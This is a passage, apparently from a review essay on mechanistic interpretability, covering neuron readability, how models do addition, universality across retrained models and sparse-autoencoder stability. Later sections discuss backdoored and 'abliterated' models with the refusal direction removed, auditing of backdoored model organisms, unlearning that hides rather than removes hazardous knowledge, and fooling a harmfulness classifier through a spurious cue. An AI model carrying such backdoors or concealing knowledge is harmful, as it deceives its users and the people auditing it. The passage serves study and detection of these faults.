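| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four model families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so larger models still need more neurons per token.

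The number of neurons does not show whether any one of them is readable, but it is too large for a list of neurons to be a usable explanation of a whole prediction. Even if every description were clear, someone would have to group the 286,000 descriptions for one token before a person could use them.

inneratom-ai also found that the figure of 7.8% for Goodfire's model depends on leaving out the shared expert. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and brings the share needed down to 12%.

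Another criticism is that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from how tokens are sorted among experts. inneratom-ai found this in two other mixture-of-experts models. The neurons in each expert looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent to that expert, but they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai had not yet run the check on that model. Cammarata reports that models with and without experts look roughly similar, which would weaken the criticism if it holds up.

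The choice of text matters as much as it did in 2021. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) observes that people want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody anticipated. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on random gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that a description should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, a modest standard that many explanations might not meet. The synthetic texts of Tigges and colleagues go beyond their corpus, but only to cases that the description already suggests.

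Other researchers doubted the larger conclusion. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is currently understood, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

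### Readable parts and the unit of a computation

The right level of description depends on whether the meaningful units are single neurons or instead clusters of neurons or directions in activation space. Tigges and colleagues list the second possibility among three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be hopeless units, and their tests do not fully exclude it. In modular addition, one short formula describes a neuron well, but it takes many neurons to identify the answer. A neuron can therefore be fully interpretable and still perform only part of the step that a researcher wants to explain.

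Shone and Dunlap's results on facts show the same thing in a language model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was readable even though it was spread across them. A researcher can study one neuron alone to learn what it adds to the answer, but has to look at a set of neurons to find where the model stores a fact such as the authorship of the fourth Gospel.

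Spreading facts across neurons in this way may also remove one of the original arguments for superposition, which is that models store more facts than they have neurons, so some neurons must hold several unrelated facts. If each fact uses its own combination of neurons, such as those for "John", "Bible" and "author", the facts can far outnumber the neurons while every neuron keeps one meaning. For example, 1,000 neurons can form about 166 million different sets of three.

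Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, places the compression in the residual stream rather than in the neurons. The need for it is certainly greater there. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write to a stream of 4,096 values, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons too would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into working parts and finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. These are reasons not to expect superposition in MLP neurons, but direct measurements on well-trained models would be better evidence.

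Crowding in the residual stream also makes it harder to trace circuits between neurons. To find a circuit, a researcher needs to know how units are connected as well as what they mean. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that two parts that never operate together can still have a strong connection in the weights because their directions in the stream overlap. They call these connections interference weights. The paper is about features, but the problem applies to any units that communicate through a stream with fewer dimensions than there are units. A researcher who reads the weights between two well-described neurons could therefore infer a circuit that the model never uses.

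In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic still described neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they contribute to several features in ways that depend on context. This conflicts with the conclusion that Shone and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, published three months later. The papers conflict partly because they use different units. A vector that reads as one concept in the J-lens may still affect many features that later layers pick up.

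Instead of reading weights, researchers can trace which neurons affect a particular answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this with gradients, which estimate how much the output would respond to a small change in each neuron. They found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as the features learned by sparse autoencoders. A circuit made of neurons therefore need not be larger than one made of features, which removes a practical reason for preferring features. Using neurons also avoids the errors that the autoencoder, a second trained network, introduces. But explaining the answer still requires describing how the neurons in the circuit combine.

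### Addition, seen at three levels

Addition is the task on which researchers have described language models at the most levels, and the accounts sound incompatible.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how single neurons contribute to arithmetic in several open models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found a small set of important neurons that act like simple rules. Each activates on a numerical pattern in the problem, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raises the logits of answers that fit the pattern. The researchers sorted the neurons by type of rule and found that the types, combined in no particular order, explained most of the models' accuracy. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

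Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined some of the same models and concluded that they do use an algorithm. They fitted the activations for a number a with a straight line and four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. Interventions showed that the models depend on this shape when they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition, and then read the answer from it. They could describe individual neurons with the same waves, but they could not isolate the exact calculation that turns two helices into one.

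Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers whose units are sparse features, then diagrammed how the active features affect one another. The raw diagram had too many features to follow, so they grouped those with similar roles by hand. The groups form two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95.

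Grouping features by hand made this explanation possible, but it is also a weakness because the groups depend on the researcher's judgment. Two researchers could draw different boundaries based on what the features seem to mean, and each may be guided by the algorithm they expect to find. They would agree more closely on the frequency clusters in a modular-addition network, because those come from a Fourier transform. Researchers usually check a group by suppressing all of it and seeing whether the rest of the diagram changes as predicted. This tests the group's combined effect, so a group could pass even if a few of its members belong elsewhere.

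### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

Much of the disagreement disappears when one asks what a neuron would look like if it read the helix. Take a neuron, invented for illustration, that follows the slowest circle and responds to the sum s:

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 65)/100) − 0.588)

The neuron is active when the sum s lies between 50 and 80, and again between 150 and 180. A researcher who tried only sums from 100 to 199 would record the rule "active when the answer is between 150 and 180". The rule and the wave both describe the neuron correctly on those sums, but only the wave also predicts its activity correctly for sums below 100.

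The two paths in Claude fit the helix equally well. The circle that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit, and the line and the slowest circle give the approximate size. The paths also show how a model could get the tens digit right without storing a carry. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the nearest to the estimate of 92. This would explain why Sutter, Yao and colleagues could remove the directions that seemed to hold the carry in Llama 3.1 8B with little effect on its accuracy, although Llama is a different model.

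"Bag of heuristics" and "algorithm" are less opposed than they sound. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is also a bag of partial rules when described one neuron at a time. McCracken and colleagues call the whole an algorithm because the rules fit together systematically, which a list of single neurons would not show.

There is one point on which the accounts could really conflict. Claude's features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" look like an entry in a lookup table, and looking up a pair of digits is not the same as adding two angles. Finding a helix does not settle the matter, because a neuron can read a helix and still act as a table entry. Let d be the distance of a number's last digit from some target digit, and define a score from the three faster circles:

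score(d) = 2cos(2πd/10) + 2cos(2πd/5) + cos(πd)

| Distance from the target digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 1.24 | 0 | −3.24 | 0 | −1 |

A neuron can then add the score of a for the target 6 to the score of b for the target 9, subtract 7 and apply ReLU. If a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, the neuron outputs 10 − 7 = 3. In every other case the scores add up to at most 6.24, so it outputs 0. Ten such neurons, one for each pair of last digits whose sum ends in 5, form a cluster that is active exactly when the answer ends in 5. The cluster as a whole depends only on a + b, as a Clock would, but its neurons work as the entries of a lookup table.

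Disabling one neuron could show whether the cluster is a table or a set of smooth waves with different phases. If it is a table, it should lose its support for 36 + 59 but not for 37 + 58, although both make 95. If it is a set of waves, its support for many sums should weaken a little.

Later evidence favours waves, at least in one model. The six Llama neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* follow waves and give the right remainder only together, as expected from the helix account. This doesn't show that Claude works the same way, but Claude's table entries are features from a dictionary whose training encourages them to be active rarely. That training may cut a smooth wave into narrow pieces that look like separate entries. Applying the single-unit test to neurons in the same Claude model would show whether the model uses a table or the dictionary only makes it look that way.

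## Which units recur when a model is trained again?

A feature or circuit may fail to reappear because someone retrained the model from different starting weights or because only the analysis tool changed. A sparse autoencoder is itself a network trained from random starting weights, so two of them fitted to the same model can return different features. Retraining the model tests universality, while refitting the tool tests only whether its results are repeatable.

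Studies that retrain the model and studies that retrain only the interpretability tool both report results "across seeds", so they are easy to confuse. Suppose two researchers each train a model, fit an SAE to it, and find that 30% of their features match. If two SAEs fitted to a single model also match on only 30%, the comparison is no evidence that the models differ. The seed results for modular addition came from retrained models, whereas Mahale changed only the analyst's choices, not the model or a trained tool.

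### Why order does not matter and rotation does

Neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in another, because the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. In the toy network that returns the larger of two numbers, swapping h₁ and h₂ together with all their weights would leave every output unchanged. Researchers therefore have to search for the pairs that correspond.

Rotating the neurons changes the network, unlike swapping them. Suppose two ReLU neurons have preactivations (3, −1), so their activations are (3, 0). Swapping the preactivations gives (−1, 3), the ReLU turns this into (0, 3), and swapping back gives (3, 0) again. Rotating the preactivations by a quarter turn gives (1, 3). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the result depends on where the axes lie.

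The next layer takes weighted sums of the activations, so its weights can undo any rotation applied after the ReLU. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) treats two neuron clusters as essentially the same representation if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns the activations of one into those of the other. Matching clusters tests whether two networks share the space their axes span, while matching neurons one to one tests whether they also share the axes themselves.

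### Retrained image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image network modelled on AlexNet, each from different starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then measured how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the same layer of another copy.

Li and colleagues paired neurons from different networks in two ways. The first matched each neuron with its best partner, even if another neuron had the same one, and the second gave every neuron a partner of its own. The two methods mostly agreed on the neurons with the best matches, but the second often gave the others much worse partners. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons for faces where another uses five, which leaves one of the six with an almost unrelated partner.

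To allow for such cases, they also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero so that each prediction uses few neurons. The strongest penalty should leave almost no neurons to predict from, so its error is a rough benchmark for a failed prediction.

| Layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 | Lowest error of group prediction | Error with the strongest penalty |
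|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.44 | 0.48 |

In the first two layers, small groups of neurons predicted a neuron in another network well, using an average of 4.7 neurons in layer 1 and 2.5 in layer 2. In the last three layers, the best prediction was only 9% to 23% better than the level that counted as failure. Li and colleagues conclude that networks share subspaces but not the particular axes within them, though their results support this only for the first two layers. Groups did not help much in layers where most neurons had no single match, and the researchers could not tell whether the networks differed or the fitting had gone wrong.

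Other studies of groups of neurons disagree about how similar retrained networks are. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) quotes the finding of *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* that retrained networks "exhibit very low similarity". It also cites a study that joined parts of different networks through a linear layer with little loss, which suggests that the networks' representations were similar.

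### Retrained language models

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. With so many candidates, some will correlate well by luck, so the researchers repeated the search after randomly rotating the neurons in each layer:

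excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among rotated directions

A neuron that scores 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with rotated directions has an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they acknowledge no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

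The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single letter of the alphabet, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and one lowers the probability that the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues take the low overall share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Correlation detects only neurons that respond to the same tokens, so it would miss the kind of match that remapping reveals in modular addition. A neuron can also have one clear meaning but no counterpart in another copy of the model, for example if that copy splits the same subject between two neurons. The small share of universal neurons therefore does not contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable.

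A coarser pattern recurred in all five copies. From about halfway through the network, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens become more common. At the very end, neurons that lower such probabilities become much more common instead. This pattern is in the mix of neurons at each depth, so it can recur even if no individual neuron has a counterpart in the other copies.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows separately trained copies of GPT-2 through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and most stayed universal. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions, but zeroing all the other neurons had little effect. If only a few percent of neurons are universal, GPT-2 could work with almost all its neurons removed. That is hard to reconcile with inneratom-ai's finding that the smallest Gemma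 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons for each token, although the models and tests differ.

### The same roles with different heads

Some evidence that researchers cite for universality comes from comparing stages of the same training run, or models of different sizes, rather than from retraining or refitting. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), for example, followed Pythia models of different sizes through 300 billion tokens of training. It did not compare models of the same size trained from different seeds.

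The models perform one of the tasks, indirect object identification, in three steps. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others pass on that name and its position, and "name-mover" heads use this information to copy the other name. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the three steps remained. Larger models used much the same steps, although Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that they had.

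The comparison favored the steps. At each stage of training, Tigges and colleagues looked for whichever heads currently filled each role, and it is easier to find some head that copies the name than to find that a particular head does. The result could still have failed if the heads in those roles had little influence on the answer, but the heads that act directly on the answer accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect. The researchers caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that they studied only one family of models.

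### Recurrent networks and their fixed points

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, feeding its state from each step into the next. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 seeds, so the study tests retraining with different settings as well as different seeds.

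In one task, a network receives occasional signals of 1 or −1 on three channels and has to remember the latest signal on each. The typical network stores each of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations as a stable fixed point, a state that it stays in until a new signal arrives. Unstable fixed points between these states direct the network from one memory to another.

To compare the geometry of the networks' activity, the researchers looked for the linear maps that best align two networks' responses to the same inputs. To compare the arrangement of fixed points, they started each network slightly away from each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it went, and drew the results as a graph. The geometry differed systematically between architectures and activation functions, but the graphs were very similar.

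Part of this agreement follows from the task, because a network that has to hold eight memories needs about eight lasting states. The unstable points and the routes between memories are more informative, since the task doesn't determine them as directly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also discarded networks that did not have the most common number of fixed points. These were fewer than 10% of the total but were the most likely to break the pattern. In another task, where the network keeps a running total, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the activation function.

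By the geometric measure, trained and untrained ReLU networks on the running-total task were more similar to each other than either was to networks with another activation function. The measure was more sensitive to the activation function than to whether a network had learned the task, so low geometric similarity does not show that two networks solve a task differently.

According to later work by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, when a model is only just able to acquire an ability, random variation between training runs produces distinct clusters of behaviour with different internal mechanisms. Averaging over seeds would hide these clusters. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average this way have already chosen to treat the differences between seeds as noise.

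### Refitted tools: a stable plane with unstable axes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model and data fixed and changed only the SAE's random seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, depended more on the seed than the older ReLU SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

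Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual SAE features reappear when an SAE is trained again. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction was within about 46 degrees of it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With far more training data, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

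The unstable features may still describe something that recurs. For example, an SAE might describe points in a plane by adding up arrows of length 1. The strengths of SAE features can't be negative, so it takes at least three arrows to reach every point. One run might learn arrows at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°, but both sets describe the same plane.

| Point, one unit from the centre | First run | Second run |
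|---|---|---|
| At 0° | The 0° arrow | The 60° and 300° arrows added together |
| At 60° | The 0° and 120° arrows added together | The 60° arrow |

Every arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so no features match, but both sets describe every point in the plane exactly. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, the choice of axes is arbitrary, even though the plane itself is stable.

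Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable features extend well beyond a plane, occupying about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Two spaces of that size must share at least a third of their dimensions, so some overlap between seeds is guaranteed. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable features by their direction in one SAE and did almost as well on another. It reached an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. The region therefore recurs, although Gerasimov and colleagues caution that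 an arbitrary choice of axes may not explain every unstable feature.

Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. When SAEs were fitted to an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across seeds, but automated descriptions of them could still score well. The seed test therefore detected a failure that the descriptions missed.

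### Agreement and faithfulness

A method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In the toy network, the cluster of h₁ and h₂ computes the absolute difference between x and y. When x − y is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, the cluster's output is 2, 1, 0, 1 or 2. Fitting the best straight line to these points gives a flat line at 1.2 on every run. That line implies that the difference between x and y has no effect on the output, when in fact the output depends only on that difference. Different results can also both be right, as with the two sets of arrows, which disagree on every feature.

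The trade-off also appears in real tools. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, only 0.3% of the features in ReLU SAEs were unstable, against 9.8% in TopK SAEs with about as many active features. But the ReLU SAEs accounted for less of the variation in the model's activations (83%, against 89%).

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, discuss the same problem for a method that divides a model's weights rather than its activations. The method splits each weight matrix into pieces that add up to the original, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. The pieces are trained so that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination. The researchers compared the method with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLP layers using sparse features. They refitted both to a small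 language model with new seeds and measured how closely each direction matched its nearest counterpart, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Tool | What it is trained to reproduce | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | Each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Weight pieces | The model's final output | 0.48 (writing), 0.52 (reading) |
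| Per-layer transcoder | The model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The model's final output | 0.35 |

Ordinary transcoders agree much better across training runs than the weight pieces do. This advantage disappears when both have the same training target, so it comes from the target rather than the type of unit. Bushnaq and colleagues consider agreement desirable but less important than faithfulness. They also doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, because many different ones might be equally faithful.

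The faithfulness test replaced all four MLP layers and varied the input to each replacement. Some transcoders trained on the final output raised the loss by as little as 0.18 under their training conditions, but by about 3 when each one also received the errors of the replacements before it. The weight pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases. This is good evidence that those transcoders do not simply copy the layers. However, they are the transcoders with low agreement, so the test does not show that the most repeatable ones are unfaithful.

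The new method is not fully faithful either. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces, the model's predictions held up fairly well after a short search but collapsed after a longer one.

### Do larger units recur better?

Larger units appear to recur more consistently partly because they are compared using weaker tests. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls one test of similarity stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For example, two models that agree on the distances between all inputs must also agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours, but models can agree on nearest neighbours without agreeing on distances. More pairs can therefore pass the weaker test, even if they have nothing else in common. Some tests cannot be ranked because neither implies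 the other, so there is no single scale from fine to coarse.

To show that larger units recur better than smaller ones, a study would have to correct for chance at both levels. Gurnee and colleagues did this for single neurons, but not for the mixture of neurons at each depth. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared geometry and fixed points in the same networks, but measured them on different scales. Bushnaq and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. Grouping the weight pieces into larger components raised the similarity across seeds only from 0.28 to 0.32. (The single pieces score lower here than in the table because both of their directions have to match at once.) Untrained single pieces scored 0.01, but the groups have no such baseline, so even this small gain could be due to chance.

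Choosing a baseline can be difficult too. Shi and colleagues examined a correction for chance that other researchers had used to compare vision models with language models, and found that it changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. They traced the reversal to picking the best-matching pair of layers before making the correction.

Groups of neurons do not always recur more reliably than single neurons. In the later layers of image networks they hardly did better, and in the networks trained on S5, the description of single neurons held more widely than the description of clusters. The evidence supports the narrower claim that retrained networks often share roles or arrangements even when different parts carry them out. This evidence is strongest for modular addition, where remapping specifies in advance which differences between networks to ignore. For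 language models, nobody has compared neurons, groups and whole algorithms across the same set of retrained copies with a suitable baseline for each.

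## How does the purpose of the explanation affect the choice of level?

Knowing which structures recur in every retrained copy of a network helps someone who is about to train another copy. It helps less with repairing one faulty network, because the fault may not occur in the other copies.

### One damaged neuron

Take a network, invented for illustration, that adds modulo 59 with equally strong waves at frequencies 17, 3 and 44 and gets every sum right. Now add one damaged neuron:

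activation = ReLU(cos(2π · 17(a − 33)/59) + cos(2π · 17(b − 30)/59) − 1.98)

The two cosines add up to 2 when a is 33 and b is 30. Changing either input by 7 lowers its cosine to 0.994, and changing it by 14 lowers it to 0.977. The neuron is therefore active only when a is 26, 33 or 40 and b is 23, 30 or 37. Suppose its output weight is 1,000 for the answer 0 and zero for every other answer. For 40 + 30, the right answer, 11, has a logit of 3, but the neuron raises the logit of 0 from −0.16 to 14.2. The network returns 0 for all nine pairs that activate the neuron and gets the remaining 3,472 sums right.

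The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem still explains well why this network is right 99.7% of the time, but it also predicts the right answer for the nine inputs on which the network fails. Sorting the neurons by frequency would not expose the fault either, because the fault lies in the damaged neuron's constant and output weight, and the neuron otherwise looks like an ordinary simple neuron of frequency 17. Training with another seed would probably produce a network without this neuron, so a researcher who kept only what recurs across seeds would discard the one part that matters for the repair.

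Other questions about modular addition need less detail. One can predict how many frequencies a network will use for n = 5,900 from the logarithmic estimate by McCracken and colleagues, without looking at any neuron. A list of each network's frequencies is more useful than a description of every neuron for predicting whether an attack on one network will work on another.

### The case for starting from the top

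Nobody has a whole-network description of a language model that is as complete as the one for modular addition. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed starting with large patterns anyway. They borrowed a contrast from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thought by neurons wired into circuits and another by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Their method belongs to the second tradition. To find the pattern for happiness, for example, it works as follows:

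1. Give the model short scenarios, each with a request to consider the amount of happiness in it.
2. Record the activations at one token, usually the last.
3. Put the scenarios into pairs, subtract one set of activations from the other, and find the main direction along which these differences vary.

This direction is called a reading vector, and a new scenario's happiness score is its position along that vector. Zou and colleagues generally used 5 to 128 pairs. Random pairs often worked, and they needed labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "happier".

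In one of their experiments, the researchers asked a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters to judge the happiness in scenarios, and sometimes added a misleading opinion from the user. The misleading opinion lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.3% to 57.7%. The reading vector's accuracy fell less, from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token and from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness". The activations therefore held information that was missing from the answers. This is useful to someone who wants to detect flattery, even without an account of how the model judges happiness.

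A reading vector can involve every value in a layer, but it covers only one concept and leaves out the steps by which the network computes and uses that concept. It is therefore not a whole-network description like the one for modular addition.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, later made a broader case with Laura Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that language models, like the weather, are complex systems with high-level regularities that would be hopeless to derive from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow single molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, and if a paragraph could capture the model, nobody would have needed such a large one.

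They also point to poor results. A study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find a group of components for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The weather comparison is a good argument about forecasting but a weaker one about faults, since a weather model wouldn't explain why one thermometer gives false readings. The argument about size also applies only to complete explanations. In the invented network, one sentence about one neuron explains all nine errors, even though there are too many weights to list in a sentence.

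Some of the failures on their list are not specific to small units. The illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, for example, affected linear combinations of neurons as well as single neurons, and a reading vector is such a combination.

Another argument, which Zou and colleagues had already made, is that circuits alone cannot explain a network, because models often behave much the same after losing an entire layer. However, a network can have both circuits and backups for them, and removing a layer that matters only for rare prompts would hardly change the model's average behavior.

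### What a summary can miss

The main objection to the top-down view is that a high-level summary of a model leaves out edge cases, which is where risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who defend the top-down view, make this objection to mechanistic explanations. It applies at least as strongly to high-level summaries, because they compress the model more than a list of circuits does.

Backdoors are a practical example. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only after a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) concerns "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the direction that makes them refuse requests. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with that word in their names, mostly uploaded by individuals, any of whom could have added a backdoor at the same time.

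Large units work well for controlling refusal, because removing one direction makes a model agree to almost anything. The backdoors were harder to control. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They built the vector from six questions that Anthropic had used in a method for catching such models. The vector worked no better than random directions, and no single vector disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

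A direction built from the trigger itself did better. The problem was therefore finding the right direction, which required knowing the trigger, rather than using directions for backdoors at all. Representation engineering has this limitation in general, because researchers have to name a concept before collecting scenarios for it, and they cannot name a behaviour they do not yet suspect. The result also concerns control, so it does not show that the six questions fail to detect a backdoor.

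Someone who studies individual neurons can still miss a rare mechanism. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and the descriptions are most precise there. Someone looking for a rare mechanism also has to consider what such a description leaves out. The neuron with a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes is harmless, but a rare mode in another neuron could be a backdoor.

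### Putting neurons to work

The second study by Shone and Dunlap tests neurons in open-weight models on safety tasks, rather than testing whether each neuron has one meaning. For each task, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and their J-lens readouts. This method doesn't require labelled examples or a newly trained dictionary of features.

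The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is expected, because a classifier can learn from the labels which combination of signals separates harmful text from harmless text. If labels are available and only accuracy matters, a trained classifier is the better choice. Neurons are more attractive when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

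Readable units can also reveal what a trained classifier has learned by mistake. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature that responded to the formatting of academic publications, which happened to accompany harmless text in the artificial training data. Researchers used this correlation to fool both a classifier built on features and one built on raw activations. Anthropic thought at the time that neurons were probably the next-best unit for finding such false cues, but less interpretable and less specific than features. A developer may therefore want to use a trained classifier for detection and smaller, readable units to check it.

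An explanation used only for steering has to meet fewer requirements. The vectors that neurons add did about as well as trained methods at steering, but this is weak evidence that neurons are the units in which the model computes. A vector can change a model's answers even if the model hardly relies on it, as with the directions that seemed to hold the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour, but the vector's effect would mislead someone who wants to know how the model works.

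Audits depend most on detail. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model, meaning one that has had further training for some purpose, with the same neuron in the original. Their test cases were "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known fault so that they can check whether an audit finds it. The faults were of three kinds:

- backdoors
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general
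- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to it

The comparison located neurons behind the trained behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap used it to build methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours.

An auditor who compares a finetuned model with the original looks for differences between them, whereas research on universality looks for what models share. Finetuning starts from the original model's weights, so neuron 12 in one model still corresponds to neuron 12 in the other. This avoids the problem of matching neurons between models trained from different random seeds. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired earlier. The method is limited when a fault arose in the original training, because there is no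 earlier version without the fault to compare with.

Their last case concerns unlearning, training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. The usual evidence of success is that the model does worse on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned material on cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some methods seem to work like a backdoor, with the subject as the trigger.

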